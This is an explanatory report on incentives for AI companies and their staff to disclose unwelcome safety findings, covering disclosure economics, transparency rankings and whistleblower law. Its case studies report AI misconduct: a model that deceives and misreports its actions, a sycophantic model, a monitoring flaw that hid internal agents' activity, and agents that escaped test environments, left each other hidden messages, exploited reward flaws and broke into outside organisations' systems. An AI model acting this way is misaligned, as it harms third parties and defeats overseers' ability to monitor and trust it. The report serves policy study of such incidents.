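# Incentives for disclosing unwelcome information about AI risks

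## What is unwelcome safety information, and who holds it?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before release, and the testers sometimes find things that would hurt the company if revealed. In September 2026, weeks before a planned October launch, tests at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed that its new model GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI shelved the launch and publicly explained why, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Another company might have released the model and kept the result secret, and an employee who objected would then have had to decide whether a warning was worth risking her job. Incentives for disclosure are the rewards, penalties and protections that affect such choices.

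Unwelcome safety information is information about AI risks that would harm the person or company holding it if disclosed. The harm may be a delayed product, a lawsuit, a lost salary or the hostility of colleagues. Much of this information concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind that of the best model.

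### Three kinds of information

A documented fact is a test result, an incident or a decision that leaves records others can check. The Astra results are one example. Another is a flaw in monitoring at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In March 2026, an evaluator from METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, found that changing one software setting caused Anthropic's monitoring system to misclassify the activity of its internal AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods). This made it much less likely that anyone would monitor that activity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the case and reports that METR thought the flaw very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Once it was found, though, anyone with the same access could check it by changing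 the setting and watching what happened.

A judgment is an estimate or forecast that no record can confirm when someone gives it. While a safety researcher at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni wrote publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. No test log could show whether 10% was too high or too low, and a listener cannot easily tell whether such an estimate is sincere, exaggerated or understated.

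An unsought finding is a risk that nobody has tested for yet, so there is nothing to disclose. Anthropic had one for about three months in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to start searching the transcripts of its own past cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's account of the review, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), adds that the two organisations the company could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

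One product launch can involve all three kinds. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests had generally looked good and that a small group of trial users had liked the update. Those were documented, favorable facts. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, which was a judgment. Nobody had tested for sycophancy before launch, so the risk itself was an unsought finding. OpenAI relied on the favorable results and launched, began withdrawing the update within days and later called the launch the wrong decision. A single case cannot show how companies usually decide, but here OpenAI overrode an unwelcome judgment without anyone needing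 to hide anything.

The distinction matters because incentives affect each kind of information differently. A court or a body that pays rewards can verify a documented fact, so it can reward disclosure or punish concealment. Paying for alarming judgments would encourage people to sound alarmed. A duty to publish bad results does not apply to a test that no one runs, and may give a company a reason not to run it.

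### What companies, employees and outsiders know

The company as a whole holds the most unwelcome safety information. Its records cover training data, test results, incidents, security and the decisions that followed from them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" across the industry, with outsiders lacking information about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release and effects after release. The main public source is the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. A system card can be long and candid, but the developer chooses what to include. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

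Each employee or contractor sees only part of what the company's files contain, but they see how that information is produced. They know which result alarmed the team, which test somebody dropped for lack of time, and who argued against release. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. This pressure may leave no trace in a report. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell a visiting evaluator in conversation about concerns they have never raised with management. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, go further and argue that employees are much better placed than any regulator to detect AI risks, because the technology changes quickly and few people outside the companies understand it. Their guide comes from organisations that campaign for whistleblowers (people with inside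 knowledge who report danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it), but their argument about knowledge seems sound, at least for regulators without technical staff.

Confidentiality agreements and equity keep this knowledge inside the company. In a confidentiality agreement, an employee promises not to reveal the company's non-public information. Equity means shares or share-like claims on the company, which form a large part of pay and usually vest, or become the employee's own, in stages over several years. Employees may lose even vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of it when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

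Outside researchers and evaluators are independent, and those who work with several developers can notice a weakness that each developer considers normal. But they usually lack access. Most test a model through an API, an interface for sending it requests from outside, so they never see the company's monitoring, internal agents or staff. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that they typically get limited technical information and little time. Developers have begun to try "embedded" assessments, which give evaluators access close to that of an employee. METR ran the first, at Anthropic, with one person working for three weeks. In the second, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators there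 could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

Evaluators also need the developer's goodwill. They normally get access through a private contract, and the developer can influence the timing and scope of the work and whether anything is published. An evaluator who publishes a damaging result therefore risks losing the next contract. Contact between insiders and outsiders is itself disputed. OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues in autumn 2026 for what it called mishandling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers.

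### Who might listen

A person with a warning can take it to managers, the board, a regulator, the press or the public. Managers can act fastest, but they are often responsible for the launch that the warning would delay. The board can overrule them if the warning reaches it. Regulators can investigate and in some places compel answers, provided their staff can understand the information they receive. Journalists and the public have no such powers and can seldom check a technical claim, but they can make a warning harder for a company to ignore.

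Different audiences need different amounts of detail, and companies already tailor what they disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a policy under which the developer publishes summaries of its test results without sensitive details, and also shares results with government, its staff, its board and the trust that oversees it. The policy did not require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests.

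In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for a way to report concerns anonymously to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They accepted that people should use this process first where it exists, but wanted them to remain free to go public where it does not.

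### When a person discloses

A simple inequality captures the choice. A person discloses when

**B + pR > qL + K**

B is the personal or moral benefit the person gains from speaking, whatever happens next. R is the reward if the report succeeds, whether in money or in seeing the danger removed, and p is the chance of success. On the other side, q is the chance of retaliation (dismissal, loss of pay, harassment or exclusion in response to the report) and L is the loss that retaliation causes. K is the burden of reporting itself, including legal fees, time and worry.

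The figures in this example are invented but plausible. An engineer values speaking up at $30,000 for the sake of her conscience and seeing the flaw fixed at another $100,000, but she thinks her report has only a one-in-five chance of getting it fixed. The left side comes to $30,000 + 0.2 × $100,000 = $50,000. She puts the chance of retaliation at 30%, the loss at $500,000 and the cost of reporting at $20,000, so the right side comes to 0.3 × $500,000 + $20,000 = $170,000 and she keeps quiet. A loss of that size is plausible, since Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median yearly pay of about $557,000 for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity.

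Several changes could tip her decision. An additional payment of $1 million for a successful report would raise the left side to $250,000. An anonymous channel that cut the chance of retaliation to 5% would lower the right side to $45,000, which is just low enough. If the law guaranteed her four-fifths of what she lost, the two sides would be equal at $50,000, and free legal advice would then be enough to tip her decision. Raising the chance of success to 80% would not be enough by itself, because the left side would reach only $110,000.

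| Remedy | Term it tries to change |
|---|---|
| Public recognition, professional reputation | raises B |
| Payments to whistleblowers; bounties (payments offered in advance for reports of a stated kind of flaw); winnings in prediction markets, where people bet on future events | raise R |
| Agencies with technical staff and deadlines for a reply | raise p |
| Anonymous channels, bans on retaliation, safe harbours (promises not to penalise people who keep to stated rules) | lower q |
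| Back pay, protection of equity and of work visas | lower L |
| Free legal help, simple reporting procedures | lower K |

A remedy that improves one term can worsen another. Suppose anonymity also halves the engineer's chance of success, because investigators cannot ask her follow-up questions. The left side drops to $40,000, below the $45,000 on the right, and she stays silent. The terms also depend on what she believes, and she may be wrong. Ganz and Koch regard the expectation that nothing will happen as the main deterrent to whistleblowing. An agency that does act will not overcome this deterrent unless potential whistleblowers know that it acts.

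A company makes a similar calculation, but it considers the reactions of customers, courts and regulators instead of an angry employer. Economists argue that a company should fare worse by staying silent than by disclosing, because buyers will assume the worst. They call this argument unraveling. But Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary scrutiny exposes well-meaning developers to legal and reputational harm and shields those who decline it. They cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that commissions an investigation can therefore come to regret having created the report. The inequality describes only someone who already knows something, so it leaves out a company's option to avoid the choice by not finding out.

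### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

The inequality predicts when people will disclose information but doesn't address whether they should. Some safety information is dangerous to disclose. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers already withhold details of how someone might use their models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that describing a model's safeguards precisely can help people break them. Other details would let a rival copy expensive research. Developers may also withhold information to protect third parties. For example, Anthropic promised a lightly redacted transcript from one of its three incidents but held back those from the other two to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered.

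Critics of the companies mostly accept this. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* agrees that trade secrets deserve protection but objects to the breadth of confidentiality agreements. One signatory, William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, defines trade secrets in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as information about internal systems that would let another organisation replicate them and so harm the company's competitive position. Confidential information is far broader. It includes any non-public fact about the company, even internal discussions and safety systems that give it no commercial advantage, so an agreement that covers all of it protects the company from embarrassment as well as from theft of its trade secrets.

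The hard cases are facts that are both embarrassing and hazardous, such as an unrepaired hole in a monitoring system. Publishing such a fact immediately may help an attacker, but a promise to publish later is easy to break. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove sensitive details from an evaluator's report but leave the evaluator with editorial control, so that the developer cannot cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The evaluator would also state whether the cuts affect the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would send the full text to the board and company executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a shorter version.

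## Why would an AI company publish bad news about its own systems?

AI companies must by law report some serious incidents, but they decide whether to publish most of their test results. A company may lose customers if it publishes a bad result, and may avoid any loss by withholding it. Yet economists have argued since 1981 that withholding bad news can be the worse choice, and AI companies do sometimes publish embarrassing findings about themselves.

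### Why silence should look like bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who know the quality of their goods when buyers do not. They concluded that nearly all of these sellers would reveal the quality even if no law required it. Economists call the argument unraveling because the sellers with the best goods stop being silent first, followed by those with the next best, and so on down.

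Suppose every AI company has run the same safety test, and the results are spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A company can publish its result or stay silent, but it cannot lie, and publishing costs nothing. Customers pay according to the result they expect. If every company stayed silent, customers would expect the average, 0.5, so every company with a result above 0.5 would do better by publishing. Only companies between 0 and 0.5 would then stay silent, and customers who realise this would expect 0.25 from them. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by publishing, the average of the rest would fall to 0.125, and so on until every company with a result above 0 has a reason to publish. A company can work through these steps in advance and publish at once.

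The argument requires that customers trust published results, know that the company has one, and are suspicious enough of silence. The company must also be able to publish without loss. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that otherwise companies with the worst results stay silent. For example, if results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishing lowers a company's value by 0.1 because rivals learn something from the report, a company with result t compares t − 0.1 with the average of the silent group, which is t/2 when everyone below t is silent. The two are equal at t = 0.2, so the worst fifth of companies stay silent. AI companies do face such losses, because a detailed safety report can help competitors or attackers.

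### When outsiders cannot tell who has tested

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, removed a different condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, some companies have no information to disclose, and outsiders cannot tell them from companies that are hiding something. A company with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test.

The same example shows how much bad news this lets companies hide. Let u be the share of companies with no result, and let t be the result at which a company gains equally from publishing and from silence. The companies with no result would have averaged 0.5 if they had tested. The companies hiding a result make up a share (1 − u)t of the total, and their results average t/2. The average for all silent companies is therefore

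**[0.5u + (1 − u)t × t/2] ÷ [u + (1 − u)t]**

Customers value silence at this average. A company with a result of exactly t must get the same from silence as from publishing, so the average must equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives (1 − u)t² + 2ut − u = 0, and the positive solution is

**t = √u ÷ (1 + √u)**

If half of companies have no result (u = 0.5), √u is about 0.707 and the threshold t is 0.707 ÷ 1.707, or 0.41, so companies that score below 0.41 stay silent. If only a tenth have no result (u = 0.1), t is 0.316 ÷ 1.316, or 0.24.

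| Companies with no result | Results that companies hide | Silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.41 | 29% |
| 10% | below 0.24 | 68% |
| 1% | below 0.09 | 90% |

As testing spreads, fewer companies hide their results, but a company that stays silent is more likely to be hiding something. This suggests unraveling should work best for tests that every developer is known to run. A frontier developer that usually reports how well its models can help with cyberattacks would attract attention if it left that result out of its next system card. Unraveling works badly for unusual tests. Before July 2026, few people would have drawn any conclusion from Anthropic's silence about its models breaking into outside organisations, and Anthropic had not yet looked for such cases.

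### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Requiring companies to publish whatever they find may encourage them to avoid testing, because a company that finds nothing can comply without publishing any bad news. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite set out this problem of test avoidance in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985).

Suppose no company has tested yet, a test costs 0.02, and outsiders cannot see who tests. Without a duty to disclose, testing is attractive. Even if customers valued silence at a generous 0.5, a company could test, publish a result above 0.5 and keep quiet about anything lower. Half the time it would publish, with an average result of 0.75, and half the time it would stay silent and get 0.5. On average it would get 0.625 before paying for the test, compared with 0.5 if it didn't test. If customers valued silence at less than 0.5, the gain from testing would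 be larger. So every company tests, customers know this, and unraveling leads companies to disclose their results.

If companies must publish every test result, silence reliably shows that a company has not tested. Customers therefore value a silent company's system at 0.5. A company that tests can expect 0.5 on average, minus the test's cost of 0.02, so it is better off not testing, and the public learns nothing. Lawsuits over bad results would strengthen the incentive not to test.

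Economists disagree about how much it matters that a duty to disclose weakens sellers' reason to investigate their products. Steven Shavell, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), argued that such a duty can still be worthwhile. He reasoned that some of the investigation it discourages would only help sellers get a higher price, and that sellers still profit from information that makes the product more useful to buyers. This argument applies better to ordinary sales than to dangerous AI models, which may harm people who never bought anything and whose losses do not affect the price.

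In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell found that a duty to disclose is better once companies have the information, since consumers can use it, but that voluntary disclosure leads companies to gather more of it. Either effect can be larger. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm its product causes even if it was careful, the two rules work equally well, because the company bears the cost of the risk whether or not buyers know about it. That result assumes the company can pay. Few could pay for an AI catastrophe, so liability alone would leave companies with much of their incentive to avoid tests.

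The main reply to test avoidance is to require companies to run the tests as well as publish the results. In the example, a company that must do both cannot gain from ignorance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, offers a version of this reply. Drawing on the history of consumer products and the energy industry, it favours requiring companies to publish information and having their safety claims independently checked. Independent checks matter because a model may look harmless if the company makes little effort to bring out what it can do. Regulators can also only require tests that someone has thought of, so companies still need some reason of their own to look for unexpected problems. For example, no rule in force in April 2025 would have made OpenAI test GPT-4o for sycophancy.

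### Do people read silence as bad news?

Unraveling also requires a suspicious audience. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a two-player laboratory game. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either show it to the receiver or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, while senders earned more for higher guesses.

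In theory, a blank message should mean the number is 1. A sender with a 5 should always show it, so a blank can mean at most 4, which gives a sender with a 4 a reason to show it, and so on down to 2. A receiver who drew no conclusion from a blank would guess 3, the average of the five numbers.

The senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. They withheld more often when they expected receivers to guess high about the missing numbers, and on average these expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback, so senders benefited from hiding low numbers.

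Companies can withhold many bad results even if only some customers trust them. In the example where every company has tested and publishing is free, if half of customers value silence at 0.5 and the other half correctly value it at t/2, silence is worth 0.25 + t/4 on average. This equals t when t is one third, so the worst third of companies can stay silent.

Procurement managers and regulators have more at stake than students guessing numbers in a laboratory, and more time to investigate. But the students had some advantages that the public lacks when judging AI companies. They knew for certain that the sender had a number, and they knew the full range of possible numbers. Players who get feedback can also learn what silence means, whereas the public seldom finds out what a silent AI company knew. An article at VoxEU, a website on economic policy, concludes that policymakers should help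 customers understand silence. For AI, policymakers might publish a list of the tests that developers usually run and note which companies have not reported a result for each test.

### How companies disclosed their agents' intrusions in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies had to decide what to say after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing.

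Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public account of the best-known case. OpenAI's agents entered its servers on 9 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). On 16 July Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by autonomous AI agents and said that the company did not know which model had powered them. OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which is based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realised that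 the attackers were its own agents. It announced this on 21 July.

OpenAI was quick if judged from 20 July, but by then it had known for weeks that its agents were escaping their test environments. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving each other messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, and those on call decided the test could continue. These details come from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

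In that report, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, and that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. But OpenAI was already under heavy pressure to explain itself. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July, and that the company promised a technical report the next day without giving a date. Fifteen American states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Outsiders could check only part of the account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked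 Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7–13 July, which leaves out both early warnings.

Anthropic's case was different because nobody outside the company had raised an alarm. On 30 July it announced the three intrusions it had found in its review of old tests, though it could probably have kept them secret for some time.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic |
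|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | from 9 July | three cases, the earliest in April |
| First warning inside the company | late May | review that began on 23 July |
| Company knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | by 24 July |
| Company's first public statement | 21 July | 30 July |
| Who spoke first | the victim, on 16 July | the company |

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported. Google confirmed a case of its own after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Among the four companies, the first report came from a victim in one case, a newspaper in another and the company itself in at least one.

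Unraveling is one explanation for Anthropic's announcement. After OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked another company, people had reason to ask every other developer whether it had checked its own tests, and "we have not looked" became a poor answer. OpenAI's admission also made it less damaging for Anthropic to report three smaller intrusions nine days later, since it would not stand out as the only company with a problem. Anthropic may equally have acted out of principle, to warn the affected organisations, or because it expected its staff to talk.

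Readers cannot tell from the timelines which motive mattered. The timelines cover only four companies, and most of what outsiders know about when each company learned of a problem comes from the company itself. The intrusions also differed in how serious they were and how easily a victim could spot them. Most importantly, the comparison includes only intrusions that became public. If another developer found an intrusion and said nothing, or chose not to search its records, that case would be missing, and companies would look more forthcoming than they are.

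The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish agent traces, the records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Traces would help outsiders check an incident they already know about, but a company would still need a reason to search them for incidents nobody has noticed.

### What transparency rankings measure

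Rankings are meant to discourage silence by counting it against a company. One of the best known comes from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which studies the general-purpose models on which other products depend. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, each submitted a report on a leading model, and the index's team wrote reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

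*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. The fall exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because Stanford made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time.

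The 2024 edition gives the best evidence that a ranking can draw out information. Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The researchers asked specific questions and published the answers side by side, so a refusal was visible. But the later fall suggests that the effect does not last by itself. Wan and colleagues observe that the large frontier developers tend to score in the middle, and suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for the top.

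A company can earn a high transparency score without publishing bad news, by describing its data, computing power and policies. The *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, comes closer to unwelcome safety information because its grades cover what companies do about danger as well as what they disclose. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Grades for information sharing, one of the index's six areas, ranged from B+ to D−, according to the two-page summary of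 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

An index of this sort can penalise companies for avoiding tests, which a duty to publish results cannot do. Reviewers criticised xAI, for example, because its tests included no data on whether its models could automate AI research, even though xAI had no bad result to publish.

However, a major limitation of the index is that it relies on public documents and companies' own answers, so reviewers can reward a company for describing its problems well but cannot penalise it for problems it doesn't disclose. The Future of Life Institute placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers, based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. By then, a team at OpenAI had already seen agents reaching the internet when they should not have, but the reviewers could not have known this.

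It is also unclear whether companies change much to improve their grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but it is impossible to tell from the index whether Meta was responding to its earlier grade or preparing for new laws in Europe and America. Those laws led several companies to publish fuller safety policies at about the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta evidently cared less about a lower grade than about falling behind. All four weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and some made any pause depend on what competitors do.

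### Customers, investors and recruits

Customers can make a company act quickly when they see a problem for themselves, as they could with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but they have much less influence over a problem that only the company's testers have seen. Buyers of AI services also care about price and capability, and a buyer who suspects every developer of hiding something has no obvious better supplier.

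Investors have mixed interests in disclosure. Someone about to buy shares in an AI company wants to know about its safety problems, while someone who already owns shares may prefer that the news stay private, at least until they sell. A company can also privately tell large investors about a risk, which protects their money without informing the public.

Recruits and staff may have more power, because few people can do the work and rival companies want to hire them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in autumn 2026 that AI companies fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. He thinks public criticism has a remarkable track record given the modest effort put into it.

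Wiblin's main example is a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately. It would have stopped American states from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans and tests, get independent evaluations or report incidents. After the text leaked, critics attacked it fiercely online. Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on states, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled it better. Wiblin thinks the promised changes are too small because states still couldn't halt a dangerous model.

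The episode shows a company giving some ground under criticism, but it does not show how much recruits contributed, because Anthropic also had to consider legislators, journalists and the states themselves. Wiblin is a campaigner urging employees to speak up, and he offers no figures on resignations or refused job offers. A 2018 case gives clearer support. Thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But the Future of Life Institute notes that between 2024 and 2026, Google DeepMind and other companies that had banned military uses gradually reversed those bans.

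Equity also weakens staff pressure for disclosure, because bad news that hurts the company hurts employees who own shares in it. Disclosure may hurt recruitment too, since a candidate choosing between two developers can compare only what each has published. If one reports three intrusions and the other reports none, the candid company may look worse to the people it hopes to attract.

### Who decides what staff may publish

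Much of what outsiders know about AI risks comes from papers by companies' own researchers. The companies usually review these papers before publication, partly to protect trade secrets and security. This review also lets them withhold a finding because it is unwelcome.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. Current and former researchers said the company had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals, particularly OpenAI's GPT-4. The same employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like an attack on a competitor.

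Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its new policies still allowed its teams to publish. A person close to the company told the newspaper that it did not block papers about security vulnerabilities and routinely published them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the problem. These accounts conflict over security papers, and outsiders cannot tell which is right without seeing the unpublished papers. The six-month delay is easier to defend than the alleged block on the Gemini paper because a fixed delay applies to both flattering and unflattering results. Blocking a paper because it makes Gemini look bad would leave a misleading impression even if every published paper were accurate.

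WIRED reported in December 2025 that, according to its sources, OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to jobs and the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for that reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI.

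Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it also puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcome and build solutions. OpenAI told WIRED that its economists did rigorous work to help the public and policymakers understand AI's effects, and that it had expanded the team's scope. Kwon's position sounds reasonable for a company deciding how to spend its own money, but applying it to publication would delay bad news most when nobody has a solution, which is when governments and workers need the most time to prepare.

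Neither dispute reveals how many papers a company refused or changed. A researcher who expects her employer to block an unflattering result may also choose another topic before there is anything to review, just as a company that must publish its results may choose not to run a test. She then has no paper to suppress and no findings to leak.

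## What does an employee risk by speaking out, and what do whistleblower laws change?

Employees can reveal a finding that their AI company keeps private, but they may lose their jobs, much of their pay and sometimes their right to stay in the country. Whistleblower laws reduce some of these losses, but most of these laws protect only people who report law-breaking, and many dangers from AI involve no illegal act.

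### What an employee can lose

For well-paid staff, the largest loss is usually unvested equity, which a dismissed employee normally forfeits. An engineer who earns $280,000 a year in salary and the same in equity, roughly the pattern that Anthropic's engineers report, would lose $840,000 in equity if she were dismissed with three years left to vest. She would also lose $280,000 for each year she spent without a salary. Vested shares are safer, but a former employee may need a private company's consent to sell them.

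Contracts can bind an employee after she leaves. Besides a confidentiality agreement, she may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company and can cover even her opinions. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that American courts generally let adults sign away their rights unless the contract would violate an important public policy. A court might refuse to enforce an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but she would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

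Trade secret law adds another risk, because a company can sue someone who wrongfully discloses a secret, and prosecutors can bring charges. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover an engineer who must describe a lawful new model design to warn officials that it is dangerous.

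Foreign employees may also depend on their employer for their visa. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. A threat to withdraw sponsorship can therefore frighten an employee who would not fear a pay cut.

Few companies develop frontier AI, and their staff know one another. In 2026, 1,386 people signed a petition asking the American government to slow frontier AI development. Zvi reports that Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. If she was right, these companies employed only about 14,000 to 17,000 people in total. A reputation for leaking, deserved or not, could reach every likely employer within days. A reputation for courage might also spread, but it would be more help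 in getting a job at a safety non-profit than at a company with secrets to protect.

### The Kokotajlo case and the "Right to Warn" letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (AI that matches humans at most intellectual work), according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI required departing staff to give up their vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts alone. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and at the time he believed this had cost him his equity, worth nearly $2 million.

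Journalists revealed the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI quickly apologised, promised to drop the terms from future contracts and told former employees that it would not take their vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) attributes the reversal to media coverage, since the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. OpenAI had trouble defending the terms because anyone could read them once they leaked. An employee who had warned about a dangerous model that outsiders could not examine might have attracted far less support.

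Kokotajlo and twelve others signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to allow anonymous reporting, stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, and let staff criticise openly as long as they protected trade secrets. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws focus on illegal activity and governments had not yet regulated many of the risks they feared.

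Lawyers for OpenAI employees also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, arguing that the agreements broke its rules. The SEC bars companies from impeding people who want to report securities violations to it, regardless of what those people have signed. OpenAI later published its internal policy on raising concerns. It also changed its contracts, but as LawAI points out, the law that had allowed them stayed the same. In most places, another developer could still ask departing staff for a similar promise.

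### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

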